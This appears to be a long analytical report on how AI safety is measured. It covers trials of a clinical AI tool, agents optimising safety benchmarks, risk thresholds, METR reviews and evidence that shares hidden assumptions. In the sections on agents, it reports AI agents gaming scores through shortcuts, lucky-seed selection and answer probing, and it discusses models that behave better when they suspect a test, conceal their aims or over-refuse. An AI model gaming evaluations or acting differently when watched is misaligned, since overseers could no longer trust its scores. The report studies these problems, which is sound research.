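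The patients' own reports were less clear. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients whose officers had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients responded to these calls. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees were among the researchers.

A second, more independent trial measured recovery as its main outcome. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI's part was to give Penda computing credits and technical advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports on 9,691 patients enrolled between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of physicians decided whether treatment had failed. Failures included cases where the patient came back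 with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or had a missed diagnosis.

| Outcome within 14 days | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 patients | 17 patients |

The notes improved again. Officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, and about the same was true for an appropriate treatment plan. Treatment failure did not clearly change. The raw rate was slightly higher with the tool, but patients were unevenly spread across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group and only 9% of the other. After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a range from 45% lower to 8% higher.

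This is a much milder result than CAST's. The tool may well help patients a little, but the trial was too small to show it. If 13% fewer treatment errors led to 13% fewer treatment failures, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%, and detecting that reliably would take more than 40,000 patients in each group. Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of the rate, and they note that detecting modest effects on rare events such as deaths would require over 100,000 patients. They found no sign that the tool caused serious harm, but they do not treat this as proof of safety.

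Care may also have improved less than the notes suggest. The software let officers copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so an officer could write a better treatment plan without treating the patient differently. In that case the tool would improve the early measure without affecting recovery. Some results fit this explanation. The trial found no difference in how often officers used antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure. In the 1,000 visits with red alerts that experts reviewed, officers fully followed the AI's advice in only 195 and ignored it in 232.

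Benefits can arrive late too. In Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer named Njeri says she would have missed an infant's heart defect without the tool. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started medication, and the child may need surgery. A count of treatment failures after 14 days would probably miss most of the value of finding the defect early.

### Keeping a comparison group for longer

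The most direct remedy is a holdout, a small random group that keeps the old version for months after everyone else has switched. At least seven platforms represented in the workshop or in public reports have tested a single feature for three months or more. Facebook's notification test lasted over a year. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can substitute for a well-run long experiment, although even a few such experiments can show whether a company's early measures are reliable for similar changes.

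For an AI company, a holdout means running an old model for some users alongside the new one. If the new model is safer, those users are denied the safer product, so the company needs a rule for ending the test early. A holdout can still be useful when updates are frequent, because comparing it with the main group measures the updates' combined effect. The comparison can't identify which update caused the harm, but it can show that users are worse off than they would have been without the updates.

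The company also needs to record the harm itself. Penda's researchers got close to this with phone calls, and in the second trial they lost contact with only about 1% of patients. A chatbot company could survey a random sample of consenting users in both groups about the harms it is most worried about. It would have to include people who had stopped using the product, and even then the worst affected might not reply.

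Trial releases can be adapted to catch late harm, but the usual week or two of A/B testing is too short. A company needs to keep a large enough comparison group until the harm has had time to appear, and to ask people how they are doing as well as counting what they click. Testers who are uneasy about a new version also need the authority to delay it, because their judgement may be the only warning available at launch. These measures work only if the company can observe the harm, or an early sign that has predicted it in long trials of similar changes, in time to prevent most of it. Trial releases are unsuitable when even the first cases would be catastrophic, because they detect harm by letting some of it happen.

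## Does raising a safety score make a model safer?

A developer can try to make a model safer before release and use a score to track progress. A score lets researchers compare hundreds of training methods quickly, and AI agents can now do much of that work. In two experiments at Anthropic in 2026, agents raised safety scores far more than experienced researchers did. Many of the gains carried over to similar tests, but neither experiment measured whether the models did less harm in use.

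### How much a weak teacher can pass on

The April experiment was about weak-to-strong supervision, training a strong model with only a weaker model's help. This setup stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The teacher judged which of two chat replies was better, and the student had to learn the task from those judgements, many of which were wrong.

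Their measure was performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between the teacher's performance and the student's ceiling that a training method closes:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score after training on correct answers − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher picks the better reply 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% if it trained on correct answers. A student that reaches 75% with only the teacher's help has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.75.

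The formula requires correct answers both to score the student and to find its ceiling. Researchers have these answers for chat replies that people have already rated, but would not have them for the problem the experiment represents, in which people can't reliably judge the stronger system's work.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap (a PGR of 0.23). Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached a PGR of 0.97 in five more days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, which is cheap for research that nearly closed the gap. However, they had far more working time than the two researchers, and they could invent methods as well as tune existing ones.

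### How the agents gamed the score

The researchers had tried to remove shortcuts from their data, but the agents found several that nobody on the team had predicted:

- In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher.
- In programming, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. They also grouped solutions by the model that had written them and worked out which groups were more often correct.
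- Some agents trained many copies of a model from different random starting points, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next.
- Some changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer.

Limiting how often agents could request a score stopped this only when the limit was about ten requests in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, and the 0.97 comes from the chat task, which was harder to game. But the agents could check their scores on the chat test as often as they liked, so part of the 0.97 may come from selecting lucky results.

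Researchers often guard against such shortcuts by testing a method on questions of a different kind. That was not enough in this experiment, because some shortcuts in mathematics and programming also worked on the harder questions the researchers had set aside. A pattern such as "the most common answer is usually right" can hold across a whole field without having anything to do with learning from a weak teacher.

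### From chat replies to a production model

The researchers next applied the two best chat methods to mathematics and programming, where they could adjust the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, about twice the best human-tuned result. The second reached 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in programming. It relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

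Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The result improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report by Wen and colleagues describes one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tried on Sonnet 4. The researchers also suspect that they got too little information from the model, because they asked it only for a one-token choice between two replies. This single trial shows that a high PGR on small models doesn't guarantee a gain on a large one, but it can't show that the agents' methods generally fail on production models.

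### Ten failures with existing benchmarks

The August experiment addressed more familiar problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 retrain small open models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training. The agents saw scores on three to five benchmarks, while the researchers kept another hidden.

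The score for each benchmark resembles PGR, but its ceiling is a perfect score:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares of the gap closed on each of the n benchmarks and takes the nth root. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, its ordinary average is 63% but its geometric mean is 43%. If a method makes no progress on one benchmark, its overall score is zero, so agents can't succeed by improving only the easiest one.

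| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of the goal in place of what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
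| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user | 26% |

Twenty-eight safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. On deception, six researchers closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents averaged 85% over several runs, according to Anthropic. One researcher's idea closed 68%, so the other five averaged about 10%. The best human idea took much the same approach as the agents' best method, training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure.

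The researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' figure. The comparison therefore mostly shows the value of trying many ideas, which quick scoring makes possible.

### How well the gains carried over

On the hidden benchmarks, the agents' top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The largest had 14 billion parameters, which is still small for a modern model.

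A harder test was Petri, an open-source audit that uses an investigator model and a judge model, as Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 did. Conversations lasted one, three or five turns, and the judge scored the worst behaviour in each from 1 (best) to 10. The retrained models did better than the originals for almost every failure and conversation length, but the gains varied a good deal, even between failures with similar benchmark results. The agents had closed about 80% of the gap on the benchmarks for both deception and prompt injection. In three-turn audits, the score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the possible improvement, while the score for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28%.

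The researchers also audited weaker methods for these two failures. On deception, a method near the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 in the audit, about the same as the winner's 5.7. A method at the bottom had slightly improved benchmark scores but scored 8.1 in the audit, worse than the original model. On prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5, close to the winner. The middle-ranked methods therefore achieved most of the improvement seen in the audit, though four methods per failure are too few to establish a general pattern. The small models may also have been close to the best behaviour they could learn.

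Using several benchmarks seems to matter. When agents optimised a single prompt injection benchmark, they closed 71% of the gap on it but only 2% on a second benchmark, and the resulting model did worse than the original on a third. The same method closed 69% of the gap on the benchmark that served as the hidden test in the main experiment. If the researchers had relied on that test alone, they would have concluded that the method worked generally.

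Other research gives reasons to expect such uneven results. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compares nine safety benchmarks and finds that many hardly correlate with one another, apart from the three that test jailbreaks.

Training a model on examples of good behaviour can also make it behave worse. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), researchers trained four models on such examples in three areas, and each model then behaved worse on the matching test.

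All ten of the agents' winning methods also lowered scores on a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. They passed the researchers' check because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The first report understated this problem, describing the methods as preserving general capability. A later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), changes this to "largely preserving" and drops "reliably" from the title.

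### What changed between April and August

Chen and colleagues blocked several of the tricks from April. Agents now had to submit a trained model, so they could no longer work out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time. A monitoring model also had to approve each method's code before training. A later search of 1,601 attempts still found cheating in 39, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of the 39 became a winning method.

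The production tests also differed, in a way that makes the August result look more like a reversal of April's than it is:

| | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Production model | Claude Sonnet 4 | An early version of Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Where the method came from | Agents had developed it on small models | An agent developed it on the production model itself |
| What the agent had optimised | PGR on chat replies | The Petri audit |
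| Result | No significant gain | 65% of the safety gap closed, against 72% for the released model |

In August, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model than the one it was training. It tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours, and the winning set had only about 2,400 examples. This suggests that a weaker model can help to train a stronger one. But nobody moved a method from a small model to a production model, the step that had failed in April. The 65% also comes from the audit on which the agent was trying to raise the score, so it isn't an independent test, unlike the audits of the small models.

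### Is the audit another proxy?

Petri is less predictable than a fixed benchmark because the auditing model generates new scenarios. It is still a quick, automated measure, and Anthropic calls such evaluations proxies for real-world misalignment. In the experiment with small models, the researchers instructed the auditor to provoke the same behaviour that the benchmarks measured. A good result therefore shows that a change extends to new conversations about a known problem, but it gives little evidence about problems that nobody specified in advance.

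Agents can also game an audit once it becomes their target. In a separate run, Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a 32-billion-parameter model's combined audit score for ten kinds of harm. The best acceptable version scored 21.6 out of 100. Another scored 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 had this fault. The researchers avoided choosing an overcautious model only because they had set a limit on refusals beforehand.

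Training on material that resembles a test can make the test less useful without making the model much safer. Anthropic trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its misalignment tests. The model did better on that test but no better on separate audits. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably, improved behaviour more broadly.

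### Why a proxy is hard to validate

Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI argue that tests like these can't settle whether a proxy works for the hardest safety questions. They distinguish between a true task, which people want an agent to do, and a training proxy, a related task that is easier to score. For example, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Their argument has four steps:

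1. Developers train an agent on the proxy because they can score it.
2. The training is useful only if the agent's skill carries over to the true task.
3. To measure whether it does, somebody has to score the agent's work on the true task.
4. If the true task is hard to supervise, nobody can score it reliably, which is why the developers chose a proxy.

If the existing honesty tests miss a kind of dishonesty, an agent can learn to predict their results perfectly and still design experiments that miss it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two solutions. Researchers could learn enough about how training generalises to predict when a skill will carry over, or find better ways to judge the true task, such as debate.

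In the August experiment, methods developed on benchmarks also worked on hidden benchmarks, audits and larger models, which rules out the simplest explanation, that they only fitted the original benchmarks. But these are all tests that a program or an AI model can score, so they don't show how the models would behave in use. The 28% and 86% for deception and prompt injection show how poorly one proxy can predict even another proxy.

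The argument is also weaker for some failures than for others. People can check whether a source supports a model's claim, so researchers could have them check a sample of answers from real use to find out whether the hallucination benchmarks had been a good guide. They can't do this for a model that hides its aims well enough to fool anyone reading its answers. Chen and colleagues chose failures with existing benchmarks and acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Their experiment is therefore compatible with the argument, and mostly covers cases that the argument doesn't rule out.

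An imperfectly validated proxy can still be useful. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends, so the researchers know answers that the agents haven't seen. If success on a proxy predicted success on many of these problems, there would be some reason to trust the proxy on unsolved ones. It could still fail if the solved problems lack whatever makes the unsolved ones hard.

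### When evaluation becomes the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. If agents can try hundreds of methods for a few dollars an hour, progress depends on giving them a score worth improving. Chen and colleagues similarly propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the results.

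Both experiments support this view. In April, the researchers worked hard to make their tests difficult to game, but the agents still found new shortcuts after the researchers patched earlier ones. In August, people inspected about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it. Chen and colleagues first described the work as comparatively safe to automate because fixes are judged against an objective benchmark rather than by a fallible human. But fallible people chose those benchmarks, and an agent that optimises a flawed one will reproduce its flaws in every method it finds.

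Designing a good evaluation is partly open-ended, since someone has to decide whether it captures what matters. Agents could help, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that flaws in agent-designed measures may be harder to spot and would spread to all the research that relies on those measures. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to judge open-ended work. However, researchers would still need some way to judge that work themselves to know whether the training had succeeded.

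Slow evaluations would also remove much of the agents' advantage. The August methods took about half an hour to train and about as long to benchmark. If a failure appeared only after an agent had worked for two days, five agents would need 60 days to test 150 methods once each. Chen and colleagues therefore expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability. They also point out that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

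Safety research that relies on scores carries over to open-ended work with some changes. Developers need to combine several dissimilar benchmarks, set limits on refusals and lost ability in advance, and keep a final test that no agent has optimised for. They also need people to check samples of the model's behaviour in realistic use, and to trust the score only as far as it agrees with those people's judgements. This works only if the people checking can recognise a failure when they see it. They can't if, for example, a model conceals its aims from everyone who reads its work. Developers then can't tell whether a rising score means the model has become safer or just better at passing the tests.

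## Do risk thresholds still work when the tests run out?

Some companies use risk thresholds, promising extra safeguards for any model that reaches a set level of dangerous ability. This works as long as models fail the tests for that ability. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of Anthropic's tests for automating AI research, so the company relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. Anthropic has since turned more to broad written assessments of risk, which draw on more evidence but are harder to check.

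### How a failed test rules out a danger

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 sets three thresholds for automating AI research and development (R&D). Anthropic worries that models with this ability could speed up AI progress so much that the company's methods for assessing risk could not keep up.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the company then requires |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | A wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours | A security standard called ASL-3, and tests for the next threshold |
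| AI R&D-4 | All the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that it has dealt with the risks from misaligned goals |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up the development of more capable models | Security against theft by governments, and stronger safeguards that it has not yet worked out |

To show that a model is below a threshold, testers reason in three steps:

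1. Any model that could do an entry-level researcher's job could pass this test.
2. This model fails the test.
3. Therefore it can't do the job.

The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a model that passes may still be unable to do the job. Even a failure is informative only to the extent that the first two steps hold. The second step assumes that testers have seen the model at its best. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs calculations on a chip. The threshold is a 300-fold speed-up, which the company equates with 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with a new set of tools but less than half that with the usual ones, so testers using only the usual tools would have recorded a failure.

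The first step can fail too. On 45 of the harder tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average, just short of the 22.5 that Anthropic had set for the checkpoint. Yet it passed most of a harder set of tests meant for the next threshold. The easier test alone would have made the model look further from automating research than the harder ones did. The result did not affect whether the checkpoint's safeguards were applied, because Anthropic had already put them in place.

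### After a model passes

Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests for AI R&D-4 could no longer help rule out that level of ability, and said it would probably stop using them. Harder tests could help, but evaluators have struggled to write them as fast as models improve. In June 2026, METR could not put an upper limit on the abilities of Mythos 5, even with its hardest software tasks, and said it would need more such tasks to do so by testing alone.

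Harder tests are also difficult to write because the remaining weaknesses lie mostly in open-ended work. Anthropic's staff reported that Opus 4.6 could not manage week-long tasks with the usual amount of ambiguity, weigh the organisation's priorities, or find simple solutions. A program can't easily score these abilities the way it can time a kernel.

A company can also change its thresholds. In one biology test, experts with PhDs use a model to help them write a plan for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders count critical mistakes out of 18. Anthropic had earlier treated an average below 4.5 as an important sign of growing ability. For Opus 4.6 it lowered the figure to 1.8, which is harder to reach, saying that this better reflected the obstacles people would meet in a laboratory. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 mistakes, so the change did not affect the result. But the group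 using the previous model, Opus 4.5, had averaged 5.6 with an extra day to work, which was close to the old threshold. The new threshold may well be more accurate, but when a company changes a limit as its models approach it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is correcting the limit or changing it for convenience.

For some tests, nobody knows where to set the risk threshold. Opus 4.6 scored 60% on a set of questions about unusual biology, while biology PhDs scored 14% on a subset. Anthropic could not say what score would indicate danger, and warned that small gains from one model to the next can make it hard to tell when a model becomes dangerous. It therefore did not use the test to rule anything out.

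### The staff survey

For the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic surveyed 16 technical employees who used Opus 4.6 at work. It asked whether better tools and three months of adjustment would give the model more than a 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Staff then contacted the other five. According to Anthropic, they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The system card reports the result as none out of 16.

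METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) raises several objections to Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. One of them never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 below 50% and one unclear. More importantly, the lowest answer available was "<50% chance". If all 16 had put the chance of crossing the threshold at 40%, which is far from reassuring, Anthropic would have got the same result.

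The follow-up could also shift the result in only one direction. Anthropic went back only to the five people whose answers implied more risk, so it could correct their misunderstandings but not those of the other eleven, if they had any. METR had no reason to think that anyone had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of those conversations. The survey's wording may have influenced people too. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see", and the survey began with an explanation that it would help decide whether the model needed the next level of safeguards.

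Even a larger and better-worded survey would still record opinions. Employees' estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Some of that range must reflect different jobs, but METR already doubted that people can judge such effects well because of its earlier experiments on developers' productivity. It was especially sceptical of forecasts about what a model could do with better tools when respondents had used that model only briefly.

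Anthropic had reason to ask people, since their daily work is closer to the ability in question than any fixed set of tasks, and this time the sample included ordinary users as well as enthusiasts. The company also admitted that its case was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and wrote the safety case that AI R&D-4 would have required. ASL-3 security was already in place, so a wrong answer would have changed little in practice. A wrong answer at AI R&D-5 would matter more, because the required safeguards are much stronger. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Mowshowitz accepted the decision to release the model but judged that the system for making such decisions had broken down, and that other companies' systems were worse.

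METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests and on months of people using Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research, rather than on the survey. That is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but the company couldn't have had it when deciding to release the model.

METR also questioned the threshold itself. If AI systems wrote all the code and ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously. Even a perfect test for AI R&D-4 would not detect this speedup, because no model would have fully replaced a researcher.

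### A slow test in a biology laboratory

In biology, researchers have compared quick written tests with a slower, more realistic outcome. Models already outperform experts on written questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting, which suggests they could help a novice make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such help works at a laboratory bench.

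The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model parts of the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025 with safety filters off, while the rest had only the internet. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

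| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the easiest core task, growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both groups, and the advantage they expected from AI did not appear.

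The models may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Partial progress was a more sensitive measure. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and a later analysis combining all the tasks estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6, so the models may also have given no benefit.

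The written tests probably overstated the danger because experts write the questions and know which answers to distrust, while the novices often did not. In one task, participants had to choose genetic material. The models frequently recommended the wrong sequences, and participants with AI asked for the right materials no more often than those without it. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

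A slow test can therefore support a threshold that quick tests no longer can, because a model that has passed every written exam may still fail to help novices complete the laboratory work. But the trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make the real task harder. To keep using such a trial as a threshold, a company would have to repeat it for new models and delay each release until the results were in.

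### From a pass mark to an overall judgement

Nobody has run a comparable trial of a model's ability to automate AI research, and assessments of that ability now draw on many kinds of evidence. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it ran a few tests but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also drew on what it knew about earlier models.

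METR later had much more access, but that did not settle the matter. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative from the published version, saying it could help competitors. Readers can't check METR's judgement the way anyone can check whether a model solved 22.5 of 45 tasks.

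The report that METR reviewed is an overall safety assessment, which uses many pieces of evidence to judge how likely a model is to be unsafe. Anthropic had practised with an earlier one, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own actions. By August 2026 these assessments had grown to 186 pages. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

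An overall assessment can account for facts that no test of a model would reveal. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside reading of that report, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons higher than before, after disclosing that a safeguard had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. It also raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

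Such a judgement doesn't commit a company to anything in particular, whereas a strict threshold triggers a promised safeguard when a score exceeds it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticises Anthropic for dropping, in the third version of its policy, its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Both have a point. A fixed rule is of little use once its tests stop working, but case-by-case judgement lets a company decide in its own favour.

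### When studies share an assumption

Overall assessments have a weakness that a single test doesn't. Suppose a developer has ten studies suggesting that a new model is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and that every study is wrong if it is:

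chance that all are wrong = 5% + 95% × 0.3^(number of studies)

| Number of studies | All wrong, if mistakes are unrelated | All wrong, with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 33.5% |
| 2 | 9% | 13.6% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 5.0% |

The 5% is the chance that every study is wrong, not the chance of a catastrophe, since the model could be safe even then. A developer that treated the ten studies as independent would underestimate the chance that all of them are wrong by a factor of more than 8,000. After the first four studies, more of the same kind barely reduce that chance, while halving the doubt about the assumption would nearly halve it. AI agents make it more tempting to treat studies as independent, because they can produce another hundred with little effort.

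Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the same theory of why models behave as they do. They say studies may be linked in this way because agents share training and data, human reviewers share biases, or the research shares methods and concepts. Some links are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique, but others are unknown. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed models couldn't do this will fail at the same time.

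Some of the evidence in Anthropic's argument may be linked in this way. To support its claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, the company cites its experience with earlier models and its tests of current ones, among other evidence. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Some behaviour tests may encourage models to behave better when they suspect they are being tested. If models do this, both kinds of evidence would be too reassuring for the same reason. Anthropic's report also includes a review by Claude, which may share blind spots with the models it helps assess.

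Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from engineers who write safety cases for other systems, who sometimes draw a map of which findings depend on which assumptions, with probabilities attached. The map makes known links explicit but can't include an assumption that nobody has noticed. Relying on only a few key studies would simplify the map, but a person or an agent would have to choose the right ones.

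### What METR found inadequate

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk from misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training.

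They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and drew only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

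A conclusion that risk is low because models can't do enough harm holds only while they remain that limited. Supporting it requires evidence of what models can't do, which used to come from tests the models failed. Many arguments in an overall assessment may assume the same limits, so a more capable model could undermine them all at once.

### A limit tied to one number

OpenAI's leaders have proposed a return to something measurable. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. As a yardstick they suggested perplexity, an idea from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity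 measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average log-probability of each correct token)

If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. A better model that gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2.

Perplexity has three of the four properties of a good check, since it is fast, takes little compute and is hard to dispute once developers have settled on a text. It also has no pass mark that all good models soon exceed. Two models that solve every task in a set of 45 get the same score, but the stronger one can usually still predict text a little better.

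Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The last two objections follow largely from the first. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long jobs without making it better at predicting text, so a developer close to the limit could keep improving its model that way.

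Developers normally want a good score, but one trying to stay under a limit might game the test by making its model worse at predicting the chosen text while keeping its other skills. Outside inspectors could make this harder by choosing the text in secret, but perplexity would still miss some of the model's abilities.

The two companies may be closer than the dispute suggests. OpenAI's proposal uses the number only to determine when a company must show that its safeguards are adequate, which would still require an overall assessment. A rough number may be good enough for that purpose if companies can't easily stay below it while their models become more dangerous. Kaplan's objections are reasons to think they could, so perplexity would probably need to be combined with other measures, including measures of performance on long jobs.

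Risk thresholds can rule out danger only while there is a test that any dangerous model would pass and the newest model fails. Laboratory trials with novices may provide such a test for some biological risks if companies repeat them with current models, but nobody seems to have one for automating AI research. A threshold for that risk can still require a company to stop and make its case to outside reviewers who can see all the evidence and have the authority to delay the model.

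## Which habits of organisations fail when results are hard to measure?

An outside reviewer who can delay a model still depends on the company's own staff to notice and report problems. Long before companies had AI agents, economists and safety engineers studied how staff respond to what their employer measures and rewards. They found that targets can draw effort away from work that nobody measures, and that a good score can hide a growing danger.

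### Paying for what a manager can count

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes a worker with two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. In one example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores can earn more by drilling the basic skills on the test, and may neglect curiosity and clear writing to do so.

Suppose an engineer divides the week between closing bug reports, which a manager can count, and looking for faults that nobody has reported, which the manager can't. An extra hour on bug reports is worth $60 to the company, and an extra hour of looking is worth $80. A bonus for bug reports will draw some time from the engineer's leisure and some from the search for faults. If the manager can count the reports exactly, the model gives:

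best bonus per measured hour = value of a measured hour − (value of an unmeasured hour × unmeasured hours lost)

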